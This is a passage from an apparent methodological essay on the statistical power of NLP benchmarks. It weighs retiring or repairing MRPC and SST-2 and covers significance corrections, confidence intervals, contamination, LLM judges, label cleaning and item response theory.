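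*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had a corrected p-value of 0.065.

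Without the correction, each of the three gaps would have been significant as a single planned comparison, since the p-values calculated from the published accuracies are between about 0.02 and 0.03. The unpaired test mattered just as much as the correction. Chandrahas had to use it because only total scores were public, and for that reason describes the count of three as an upper bound. If Wang's rule holds here, pairing would halve the variance, and all three gaps would be significant even after Holm's correction. Publishing each model's answers to every question can therefore help as much as doubling the size of the test.

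A team that names one rival model in advance and makes one comparison can use the 5% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons. But if it tries ten versions of its own model and reports the one that beats the rival, it has made ten comparisons and needs the correction, whether or not it discloses the other nine.

### When the normal approximation fails

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using it to approximate averages over many examples, but the approximation is poor when there are few. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small test sets of 3 to 100 questions. They drew each model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1 and checked how often the usual 95% confidence interval contained it. The interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and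 less often with fewer.

High accuracy makes this worse. For a model whose true accuracy is 97%, about that of the leaders on SST-2, the usual interval from 100 examples contains the true value only about 80% of the time. A model that makes no errors gets an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. If it makes one, two or three errors, the interval extends above 100%, however large the test set is. The number of errors therefore matters at least as much as the number of examples.

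Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples and is available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian interval. On SST-2's full test set, the choice of interval makes almost no difference. With 51 errors, the usual interval runs from 96.4% to 98.0% and Wilson's from 96.3% to 97.9%.

When comparing two models, what matters most is how many examples they disagree on, which may be only about two dozen on MRPC's validation set. For paired right-or-wrong answers on small sets, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. If one model wins nine of eleven disagreements, the exact conditional test gives p = 0.065 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.039.

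The two groups disagree about which confidence intervals to use for such comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian intervals were reliable on small test sets. In Arawjo's simulations, a simple adjusted formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than Bowyer's Bayesian method. Arawjo also tested a wider range of alternatives, so the formula is probably the better default. Both groups advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test examples. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap methods Arawjo tried reached 95% coverage, even with 100 examples.

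Small test sets are even harder to use when their examples are related, because the examples may come from only a few sources. When Qiu took 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects and resampled whole projects to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. A sample from one project can't show how much projects differ, so that information has to come from earlier results.

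The usual sample size requirements apply to very hard tests once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, because two models' scores can then differ by luck, just as they can on easier tests. Some developers of very hard tests may feel that a few tasks are enough because nobody can solve them by guessing. Wang accepts this in the extreme case where a model solves an important open problem, since one such result is convincing.

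## The argument for retirement and the objections to it

Card and colleagues were cautious in recommending retirement. They called MRPC and SST-2 extreme cases and wrote that "it is worth considering whether it is time to retire" them from model comparisons. For tasks that can no longer detect typical improvements, they wrote that authors "should consider expanding the test set or retiring the task". Until then, they advised researchers to choose a larger dataset unless they expect a gain above the minimum detectable effect (MDE), and to put little emphasis on small improvements over the previous best model.

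The argument for retirement needs four premises:

1. The gains that researchers can expect on MRPC and SST-2 are smaller than the MDE.
2. A comparison with too little power cannot support a claim of improvement.
3. Researchers still make such claims on these datasets.
4. Nobody can restore the missing power at a reasonable cost.

Retiring the two datasets would change nothing if researchers had already stopped comparing models on them. If larger test sets were cheap to build, expanding the datasets would be better than retiring them.

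### Weaker models and larger gaps

Card and colleagues compared expected gains with the MDE for the strongest models of May 2020, but weaker models can differ by much more. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on all of SST-2's training data instead of 1,000 examples, its accuracy rose by 4.5 points. The 1,821 test sentences are easily enough to detect a gap of that size.

Many of the 2026 papers that still use SST-2 study models with scores well below the record. These papers compare ways of fine-tuning a large language model on hardware with little memory. Ordinary training calculates how each weight affects the model's errors, which takes far more memory than running the model. Zeroth-order methods instead shift the weights slightly in a random direction, run the model, check whether its errors grew or shrank, and adjust the weights accordingly. Training this way is slow, and researchers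 often use only about 1,000 training examples. The usual baseline is a method called MeZO.

*SubZero+* (2026) lists SST-2 accuracies from 90.8% to 94.4% for five such methods on OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. If these scores come from the 872 validation sentences, the agreement regression gives an MDE of about 2.3 points. Only two of the ten gaps between pairs of methods exceed that, and both are between the best method and the two worst. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, the same five methods score within 1.5 points of each other. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports a much larger gain, 8.1 points on SST-2 for a LLaMA model with three billion weights. That gain would exceed the MDE even if the weaker method scored only 80%, in which case the MDE would be about 3.5 points.

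Some current comparisons on SST-2 therefore have enough statistical power, and a rule against all of them would discard sound evidence. But the power comes from restricting how the models are trained. Bowman and Dahl leave few-example training out of their proposals for better benchmarks because they want to measure how well a model can do a task when researchers are willing to collect the data it needs. A large gap between two zeroth-order methods is evidence about training with little memory, but hardly any evidence about which model is best at judging sentiment.

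### Claims pooled over several tasks

Few of these papers rest their main claim on SST-2 or MRPC alone. They report an average over several tasks, as the GLUE leaderboard does. Card and colleagues left the power of such pooled claims to future work, but their figures allow an estimate. Chance errors on different test sets are independent, so they partly cancel in an average. For an equally weighted average over $K$ tasks,

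$$\mathrm{MDE}_{\text{average}}\approx\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\mathrm{MDE}_1^2+\dots+\mathrm{MDE}_K^2}.$$

The table applies this to the GLUE test sets scored by accuracy and gives the MDE and average claimed gain that Card and colleagues list for each. MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, counts twice because it has two test sets. The approximation is rough for WNLI, which has only 147 examples.

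| Test sets in the average | MDE of the average (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All eight | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Seven, without WNLI | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| Five, without WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 | 0.33 | 1.56 |

A model that gained the usual amount on every task would easily pass any of these thresholds. Pooling the tasks therefore answers the complaint about statistical power well, but it is a poor reason to keep MRPC and SST-2, because they add more noise than signal to the average. Removing them slightly lowers the average's minimum detectable effect (MDE) and raises the expected gain.

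The averages in the fine-tuning papers are less reliable because they include even smaller datasets. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares methods on OPT-30B over five tasks, including SST-2. Its best new method averages 69.50%, against 68.78% for an older method, LOZO. One of the five tasks, the pronoun test WSC, has 104 validation examples, so changing one answer moves the average by 0.19 points, and changing four could erase the lead. The new method scored higher than LOZO on only three of the five tasks, and WSC was one of the two where LOZO did better.

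*Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) trains only one layer of the model and reports a nine-task average 0.57 points above MeZO's and 0.03 points above Sparse-MeZO's. One of the nine tasks is COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event and has 100 validation examples. One more correct answer on COPA would raise the average by 0.11 points, nearly four times the lead over Sparse-MeZO.

A pooled claim also means only that a model is better on average over these particular tasks, and the model may still be worse at detecting paraphrases. Five tasks are a very small sample for claiming that a method will do better on tasks in general. Even a method that won on all five would have a two-sided p-value of 0.06 on a sign test, which treats each task as a coin toss.

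### What an underpowered result can support

Card and colleagues write that a badly underpowered experiment "cannot provide useful evidence" that one model is slightly better than another. This is too strong as a general statement about significant results.

Lengersdorff and Lamm (2025), in *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?*, examine the same inference in psychology, where many researchers believe that a significant result from a low-powered test is probably a fluke. They object that this criticism requires Bayesian statistics, because the usual theory of significance testing assigns no probability to whether an effect exists. But a Bayesian calculation can count a low-powered result as real evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths*, they add that power depends on the assumed effect, so a critic should say which effects are plausible and which of those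 the test would miss.

The table quantifies this for MRPC and SST-2. If two models are equally accurate, a test at the 0.05 level finds the new one significantly better about 2.5% of the time. If the new model is better, the probability of that result is the test's power. Dividing the power by 2.5% gives the factor by which a significant result should raise the odds that the model has the stated gain rather than none. The last column gives the chance that the better model scores higher, whether or not the difference is significant. The calculations use the test sets, the best accuracies of May 2020 and a normal approximation.

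| True gain | Power | Factor for a significant result | Better model scores higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MRPC, 0.63 points (average claim) | 20% | 8 | 87% |
| SST-2, 0.57 points (average claim) | 36% | 14 | 95% |
| MRPC, 0.03 points (forecast) | 3% | 1 | 52% |
| SST-2, 0.18 points (forecast) | 8% | 3 | 70% |
| Any gain equal to the MDE | 80% | 32 | over 99% |

If typical gains are still as large as past claims, a significant result on either dataset is some evidence that the new model is better, though much weaker evidence than a test with 80% power would give. The result probably also exaggerates the gain. If gains have shrunk to the forecast sizes, a significant result on MRPC is almost no evidence of improvement.

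Two conditions limit how much of the published record this can support. The factors apply only to significant results, and most papers in the survey by Card and colleagues reported no significance test. The factors are also valid only if the researchers ran one comparison and would have reported it whatever the outcome, which excludes a team that reports its best run out of ten. Lengersdorff and Lamm also assume honest reporting, and say that selective reporting ruins the evidence from large and small studies alike.

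The last column of the table matters more to someone who has to choose a model. An engineer deciding between two sentiment classifiers of equal cost should take the one with the higher score. If the true gap is 0.57 points, the higher-scoring model will be the better one 95% of the time, and choosing the worse one would add only about six mistakes per thousand sentences. The engineer does not need a significance test, because they must pick one anyway.

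The same applies to choices made during development. *TLoRA+* (2026) searches over training settings on MRPC, and four of them score 0.8946, 0.8971, 0.8995 and 0.9020. These scores correspond to 365, 366, 367 and 368 correct answers out of the 408 validation pairs.

A published claim of progress needs stronger evidence than a choice between classifiers does, because other teams may adopt the method, build on it or use it as a baseline, and they can wait for a better test. Low statistical power therefore weakens MRPC and SST-2 as evidence of progress but leaves them usable for low-stakes choices. An engineer with real customers would still do better to test both classifiers on the customers' own text.

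### Comparisons published in 2026

Researchers still compare methods on SST-2 and MRPC, though hardly anyone seems to be trying to set a new GLUE record. The comparisons come mostly from work on efficient fine-tuning, where researchers report results on these two datasets alongside others.

Besides zeroth-order training, much of this work concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, $\Delta W=BA$, which together contain far fewer numbers than the original. A higher rank, the inner dimension of this product, allows a wider range of corrections. Researchers have published dozens of LoRA variants.

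Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LAARA*, propose a LoRA variant that gives a higher rank to layers whose weights matter more to the model's errors. They write that it achieves the best performance across all GLUE tasks, but in their table another variant, AdaLoRA, scores higher on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity. On SST-2, LAARA averages 96.02% over three runs, compared with 95.76% for the next-best efficient method. These scores must come from the validation set, because no three runs on the 1,821 test sentences could average to either number. LAARA's lead is therefore about two of the 872 validation sentences. On MRPC, it leads by 0.21 points of F1, or roughly one sentence pair. The results table gives no measure of spread or significance test.

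*AIM-ZO* (2026), which proposes a zeroth-order method, reports much more. It names the official validation set, gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, and counts the seeds on which each method scored best. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) averages three runs per method and names SST-2 among the tasks where its gains are especially clear, but two of the older methods in its table differ by 0.1 points on that task. A thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), compares LoRA variants on four of the smallest GLUE tasks, again with three seeds.

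The table lists some of these gaps alongside the MDE for comparing single runs, assuming that every score comes from the standard validation set.

| Work | Dataset | Scores compared | Gap in answers | Runs per method | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tripathi and colleagues | SST-2 | 96.02% and 95.76% | 2 of 872 | 3 | 1.8 |
| *AIM-ZO* | SST-2 | 92.87% and 92.50% | 3 of 872 | 5 | 2.3 |
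| *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* | SST-2 | 89.5% and 89.4% | 1 of 872 | 3 | 2.6 |
| *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* | MRPC | 87.7% and 86.9% | 3 of 408 | 3 | 4.4 |

Averaging several runs lowers the MDE by at most a factor of the square root of the number of runs. Even then, every gap in the table is less than half the smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect.

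Some researchers use even fewer examples. *StructZO* (2026) evaluates on 512 validation examples for most tasks. On that many SST-2 sentences, two models with about 92% accuracy would have to differ by about three points for the difference to be statistically significant.

These few papers show that underpowered comparisons on MRPC and SST-2 continued after the leaderboard became saturated. They come from a search for recent uses of the two datasets, so they cannot show how common such comparisons are.

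### Whether better reporting would be enough

A natural objection to retirement is that the problem is the claims papers make about their scores, rather than the benchmarks. If every paper named its split, repeated its runs and tested for significance, readers could discount small gaps between models.

*AIM-ZO* shows that good reporting can help readers see that evidence is thin without making it any stronger. Its method beat MeZO on SST-2 with all five seeds, by 0.37 points on average. A sign test on five wins out of five gives p = 0.06, so even winning with every seed falls short of significance. All five runs were also scored on the same 872 sentences, and another set could have favoured MeZO.

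A small spread between seeds can also make a gap between models look more reliable than it is. In the thesis, the MRPC scores have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the 0.8-point gap is nearly four standard errors if only the seeds vary. But the choice of sentence pairs adds much more uncertainty. For single runs on 408 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Averaging three runs could reduce it to 0.8 at best, so the gap is no more than one standard error.

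The thesis also reports that its new method does not beat Asymmetric LoRA, a rival with less capacity, on the chosen GLUE tasks. It attributes this to the tasks, since extra capacity should help only where full fine-tuning does much better than Asymmetric LoRA, and on these tasks it does not. Even careful reporting would not let such tasks separate the two methods.

Moving to a larger dataset would not fix other faults, such as badly chosen learning rates. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) retested 20 variants at a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the variant LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by more than 11 points at a very low learning rate. At a better rate, the best variant led plain LoRA by 0.08 points, 75.59% to 75.51%. The study reports that plain LoRA also performed well against most variants on GLUE.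 *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten methods and likewise concluded that badly chosen learning rates had given a false sense of progress.

A bigger test set would have made researchers more certain of that 11-point lead, but it would not have shown that the baseline was badly tuned. Better reporting and fairer baselines are therefore worth demanding on any benchmark. They would stop most of the overclaiming on MRPC and SST-2, but researchers comparing two methods with close scores would still not know which is better.

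### Reasons to keep the datasets

The most obvious reason to keep these benchmarks is continuity. Scores on SST-2 go back to 2013 and on MRPC to 2005, and a new method's score means more when readers can compare it with old ones. Such comparisons work for large changes, such as the rise from about 90% to nearly 98% on SST-2 between 2018 and 2022, but they work badly for small ones because the same method often gets different scores in different papers. MeZO on OPT-1.3B has an SST-2 accuracy of 90.2% in *SubZero+* and 89.4% in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces*. LOZO on OPT-13B has 92.4% in *SubZero+* and 91.7% in *StructZO*. These discrepancies are larger than many of the gains the papers report. Researchers therefore have to rerun the baselines anyway, and they could do so on another dataset.

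Saving computation is a better argument, particularly for groups with few computers. MRPC has only 3,668 training pairs, so a team can fine-tune a modest model on it many times. Jordan's 1,000 runs would have taken far more computation on a large dataset. But most of the saving comes from the small training set. *AIM-ZO* allows each method 40,000 forward passes for training, where a forward pass is one run of the model on a batch of text. Scoring 872 sentences one at a time adds about 2% to that, and scoring 5,000 would add about 13%. A poorly funded group therefore has much less reason to want a small test set than a small training set.

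A fixed set of tasks also makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever dataset favors their method. Bowman and Dahl warn that the lack of a trustworthy benchmark discourages newcomers and lets specialists cherry-pick their evaluations. Retiring MRPC and SST-2 without agreeing on replacements could make this worse. The concern is valid, but the two datasets offer only partial protection, since a team can still choose among splits, sample sizes, metrics and seeds.

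The strongest argument for keeping these benchmarks is that they help catch broken systems. A fine-tuned model that scores 68% on MRPC has probably learned only to answer "equivalent" every time, and one that scores 50% on SST-2 has learned nothing. A working model would score more than ten standard errors higher on either validation set, so both sets are large enough to detect these failures.

Readers who know a dataset well can also question a suspiciously high score that they might accept on an unfamiliar one. *LoRA-Diffusion* (2026) fine-tunes a language model that produces text by filling in masked words, and measures how often it predicts the masked label. Three of its five training methods reach 100% on MRPC's validation data. The paper warns against reading this as saturation and attributes it to the labels being single tokens, the units in which a model reads text. But when people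 agree unanimously, they reject one in ten of MRPC's labels, so a model that judged paraphrases could hardly match every label. Either the answer was available to the model or the metric measures something other than paraphrase judgment.

Retirement in the sense used here would rule out only one of these uses, close comparison with old scores, which the data cannot support. A paper could still report SST-2 and MRPC scores as evidence that its method works at all, provided it drew no conclusion from a lead of two test examples.

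### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included test examples. Contamination would be a reason to retire a benchmark even if its test set were huge. The severity of the contamination depends on whether the training data included only the sentences or the labels as well.

The most specific evidence comes from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which studied C4, a collection of web text used to train T5 and other models. Ignoring capitalization and punctuation, it found exact copies in C4 of 11.0% of SST-2's test sentences (about 200) and, in MRPC's test pairs, of 2.7% of the first sentences and 2.7% of the second. The overlap is unsurprising because the sentences came from film reviews and news on the web. The study found no sign that C4 contained labels from hosted copies of the datasets.

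Even if a strong model had learned the labels of those 200 sentences, its accuracy would rise by only about 0.3 points, because a model with 97.2% accuracy would otherwise get just five or six of them wrong. Still, 0.3 points is about half the average claimed gain on SST-2.

Later searches give broader but vaguer results. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large text collections for documents containing all parts of a test example. It reports finding GLUE examples in some of the collections, including C4 and RedPajama, and concludes that the affected benchmarks cannot be used for fair evaluation. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) gathered 566 reports from 23 contributors. GLUE appears in the reports for C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the paper counts any contamination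 above 0% as an event, and a summary for GLUE as a whole does not show which of its nine tasks are affected.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tested whether models had seen training examples of tasks they were supposedly attempting for the first time. They asked models to produce examples from each dataset. Three later models in the GPT-3 series did so for SST-2 and two for MRPC. The test did not require an exact match, so a model that only knew what a labelled film review looks like could pass. Li and Flanigan also searched the data used to turn LLaMA into Alpaca and found eight SST-2 examples and none from MRPC. Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2 and 0.7 points lower on MRPC. That pattern fits contamination, but Alpaca gained even more, 24.2 points, on a dataset with no examples in Alpaca's training data.

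The most serious risk is that labelled copies of the test sets are easy to find. *DCR* (2025) took SST-2's test labels, which GLUE's version leaves out, from another copy on Hugging Face. The labels for MRPC's test pairs have been public for longer. Anyone assembling training data from the web could include either file by accident.

Contamination matters less when two LoRA variants start from the same pretrained model, because both inherit it and much of its effect cancels out. But when a researcher compares two different language models without fine-tuning, one may have been trained on the answers and the other not, and no significance test can correct for that. For such comparisons, contamination is probably a stronger reason to avoid MRPC and SST-2 than their size is.

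It does not favour every larger dataset, though. The same study of C4 found copies of 53.6% of QNLI's Wikipedia sentences, but only 1.8% of its questions. A researcher who switched from SST-2 to QNLI for more statistical power would be using text that models are much more likely to have been trained on.

### Retiring or expanding

The choice between Card and colleagues' two options depends on the cost of new examples. Detecting the average claimed gains would take about 8,900 more pairs for MRPC and 3,700 more sentences for SST-2. For MRPC, that is more than the 5,801 pairs that Dolan and Brockett's judges originally labelled. For SST-2, three ratings per sentence would come to about 11,000 ratings, less than 2% of the number that Socher and colleagues collected. The claim that restoring the missing statistical power is too expensive is therefore much less convincing for SST-2 than for MRPC,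 unless wrong labels already leave no room for improvement.

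## Repairing a saturated benchmark

Expanding the test set is the most direct remedy for low statistical power. Researchers can also correct the labels, give more weight to the most informative examples, or score models on the probabilities they assign to the answers. Some of these repairs make a benchmark look less saturated without making comparisons on it more reliable.

### Adding test examples

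Moving 3,700 of SST-2's 6,920 training sentences into its test set would let researchers detect the average claimed gain without any new labels. But this would leave only about 3,200 sentences for training, and researchers would have to delete every training phrase that came from a moved sentence. They would also have to retrain every model being compared, because the existing versions were trained on the moved sentences. Collecting new sentences would avoid these problems. About a fifth of them would be neutral, so a team would need to rate around 4,600 to get 3,700 usable ones, or nearly 14,000 ratings at three per sentence.

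The best source for MRPC may be the 14,773 pairs that passed Dolan and Brockett's filters but that their judges never labelled. About 8,900 of them would be enough. If nobody still has the pairs, a team would have to repeat the 2005 procedure on other news articles, and the result might not match the original.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain.

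The order of the models hardly changed, and the best CIFAR-10 model stayed first even though its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Rankings were less stable among models with similar scores. On ImageNet, the first- and fourth-ranked models had been 0.4 points apart. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, where the former fell to third and the latter rose to first.

Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, the opposite of what would be expected if teams had been tuning their models to the old images. Each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new ones, and each point on ImageNet to 1.11. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to slightly harder images. To check, they built three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates, varying how often crowdworkers had recognized the images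 as members of their class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched its recognition rate and 2.1 points higher on the set of most recognizable images.

An expanded MRPC could shift in the same way, since the original judges largely decided for themselves what counted as equivalent. Before comparing old models with new ones, researchers would have to rescore the old models on the new pairs.

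Harder examples spread models' scores out, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of examples needed to tell two models apart. On the CIFAR-10 trend line, a model with 97% accuracy on the old images has about 91% on the new ones. Its lead over a slightly weaker model becomes 1.69 times as large, but its errors roughly triple, and its disagreements with other models probably do too. The number of examples needed is proportional to the disagreement rate divided by the square of the lead, so it would stay about the same.

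Adding examples of the same kind does not change the label ceiling, but it lowers the minimum detectable effect (MDE), so researchers can measure whatever headroom remains. This would make either dataset useful again for comparing models if they still have half a point to gain.

### One label or several per example

MRPC and SST-2 both combine several people's judgements of each example. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when the labelling budget is large and the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers, it is better to label more examples once each than to take majority votes on fewer.

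Suppose each label is correct with probability $q$. When two models give different answers, a wrong label gives the point to the wrong model, so the expected gap between their scores shrinks from $\Delta$ to $(2q-1)\Delta$. A majority of three labels is correct with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, which makes the expected gap $1+2q(1-q)$ times as large as with single labels. That factor is at most 1.5. Using the three labels on three different examples instead divides the standard error by $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$, which always helps more. The proof covers only large numbers of labels, but Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for smaller numbers and found no exception.

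MRPC's judges agreed on 84% of pairs, the rate expected if each judge were right about 91% of the time. Under that assumption, a pair labelled by the original procedure takes 2.16 judgements on average, including tie-breaks, and gives as much statistical power as about 1.35 pairs with single labels. Adding 8,900 pairs by the original procedure would take about 19,200 judgements, while labelling 12,000 pairs once each would give the same power with 12,000. The original procedure would take less work overall only if finding each new pair took as much work as making more than about 2.4 judgements.

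Single labels make scores harder to interpret. If judges are right 91% of the time, even a perfect model would score only 91%. Random label errors also lower the scores of imperfect models, so the benchmark would look saturated and still rank models better. The theorem can fail if label errors favour the worse model, for instance because that model was trained on part of the test set.

Researchers can save even more labelling when they want to compare only two models on a two-way task. Examples on which both models give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy, so they don't need labels. To detect the average claimed gain on MRPC, a team could run both models on 10,600 unlabelled pairs and label only the 570 or so on which the models disagree. For SST-2, the team would label about 125 of 5,500 sentences, plus some neutral ones to discard. The labellers should not know which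 model gave which answer. Every new model brings new disagreements to label, so this method suits a single paper better than a leaderboard. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) applies a similar idea to generated text, selecting the most informative examples for people to evaluate.

### Language models as judges

Language models could label new examples more cheaply than people, but a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that share its mistakes. Suppose a judge labels 90% of MRPC pairs correctly. A model that gets all of those pairs and half of the rest right has a true accuracy of 95%, and it also matches the judge's labels 95% of the time. A perfect model would match them only 90% of the time, so it would rank lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove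 that when binary classifiers are all correct on every example the judge gets right, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse of their true order.

Even a judge that agrees closely with human labels can rank two models in the wrong order. If its verdicts match the true ones with probability $r$, its estimate of a model's accuracy can be off by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. The ranking is therefore guaranteed to be right only if the models' true accuracies differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a difference the size of the average claimed gain on MRPC and SST-2, this requires agreement of about 99.7%.

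A team can correct the bias by having people label a random subset of the examples, measuring how far the judge's scores differ from the human ones on that subset, and adjusting the judge's average over all the examples to match. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is scoring, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The judge's verdicts multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For such a judge, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2.

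In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which tests conversational answers, right-or-wrong verdicts from AI judges more than doubled the effective number of human labels only when leading models judged a much weaker model.

The limit is looser for many current comparisons on SST-2 because the models score well below the record. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model under test, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. These limits apply to estimating one model's accuracy, not directly to paired comparisons. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another correction, which builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. On MRPC, a judge would also have to apply Dolan and Brockett's loose standard of equivalence, which even human workers found hard to match.

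### Correcting the labels

Correcting wrong labels raises the score that an accurate model can reach and removes noise from comparisons. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Inspecting only these questions saves labour, but it misses a bad question if every model gives the official answer.

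They then tested 24 versions of models available in January 2025. The first four benchmarks in the table contain mathematics problems, and the last tests pronouns.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after cleaning | Share of model errors due to the benchmark | Errors per model after cleaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiArith | 174, 171 | 89% | 0–2 |
| SVAMP | 300, 273 | 77% | 0–13 |
| GSM8K | 300, 274 | 48% | 1–19 |
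| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270, 268 | 5% | 1–62 |
| Winograd WSC | 200, 195 | 10% | 3–39 |

Cleaning did little to restore differences between the best models. On GSM8K, 14 of the 24 model versions made between one and five errors. Under the exact conditional McNemar test, a lead of fewer than six answers is never significant, so the test cannot distinguish any of those 14 from one another. The two benchmarks in the table with the widest spread of scores needed hardly any cleaning. They separated models because some models really could not answer some of the questions.

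Vendrow and colleagues instead wanted to find out whether models make mistakes on simple tasks. Cleaning served that purpose well because, once they had removed the bad questions, the remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. No model answered all 274 GSM8K questions correctly.

How much correcting the labels would help MRPC depends on the share that are wrong among the pairs on which two models disagree. If the share is 5%, correcting them would reduce the number of pairs needed to detect the average claimed gain from 10,600 to about 8,600. If it is 25%, correcting them would double the measured gap and reduce the number needed to about 2,650, which is still more than MRPC has. Correcting labels would therefore probably not be enough on its own, but it would reduce the number of pairs that have to be added.

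SST-2 may be more like the easy mathematics sets. The best model of January 2022 got 38 sentences wrong. If most of those sentences are mislabeled, correcting the labels would raise the best score almost to 100%, and a better model would still have almost no room to score higher.

### Choosing and weighting examples

On a saturated benchmark, every strong model gets most of the examples right, so those examples cannot separate the models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates which examples can. Researchers record which models answered which examples correctly and fit a curve for each example. In the version that Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used, the probability that a model gets an example right is

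$$P(\text{right})=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,S\big(\alpha(\theta-\beta)\big),\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ is the example's difficulty, and $S$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The discrimination, $\alpha$, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The guessing parameter, $\gamma$, is the chance that a very weak model gets the example right.

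If guessing is negligible, the information an example gives about a model's ability is proportional to $\alpha^2p(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the example's discrimination and $p$ is the model's chance of getting it right. At equal discrimination, an example with a 50% chance of success is about nine times as informative as one with a 97.2% chance.

In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, an early use of the method in NLP, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) built a test of whether one sentence follows from another and found that high accuracy does not always imply a high ability estimate. Vania and colleagues later compared 29 datasets, using the answers of 18 models at five stages of training. For each example, they measured how steeply the estimated chance of a correct answer rises with ability at the level of the best model. If the chance barely rises there, the example can no longer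 distinguish that model from a better one. HellaSwag and the reading-comprehension set Quoref were among the datasets with the most useful examples. MNLI appeared largely saturated despite having nearly 10,000 test examples in the study, so size alone does not keep a benchmark useful. The 29 datasets did not include MRPC or SST-2.

In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied the theory to SQuAD 2.0. They ranked the same models on different samples of its questions, and rankings by estimated ability were more consistent than rankings by accuracy, mainly when the samples were small. The method also found likely label errors. If weak models answer a question correctly more often than strong ones, the question has negative discrimination and its official answer may be wrong. This would be an easy way to choose MRPC pairs for relabelling.

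Recent work shows why choosing the hardest examples is not enough. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) analysed OpenML-CC18, a collection of classification datasets, and rated only about a sixth of them as challenging. The hardest group had negative average discrimination. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes gaps in coverage, where a model improves greatly at a level of difficulty for which the benchmark has few or no questions.

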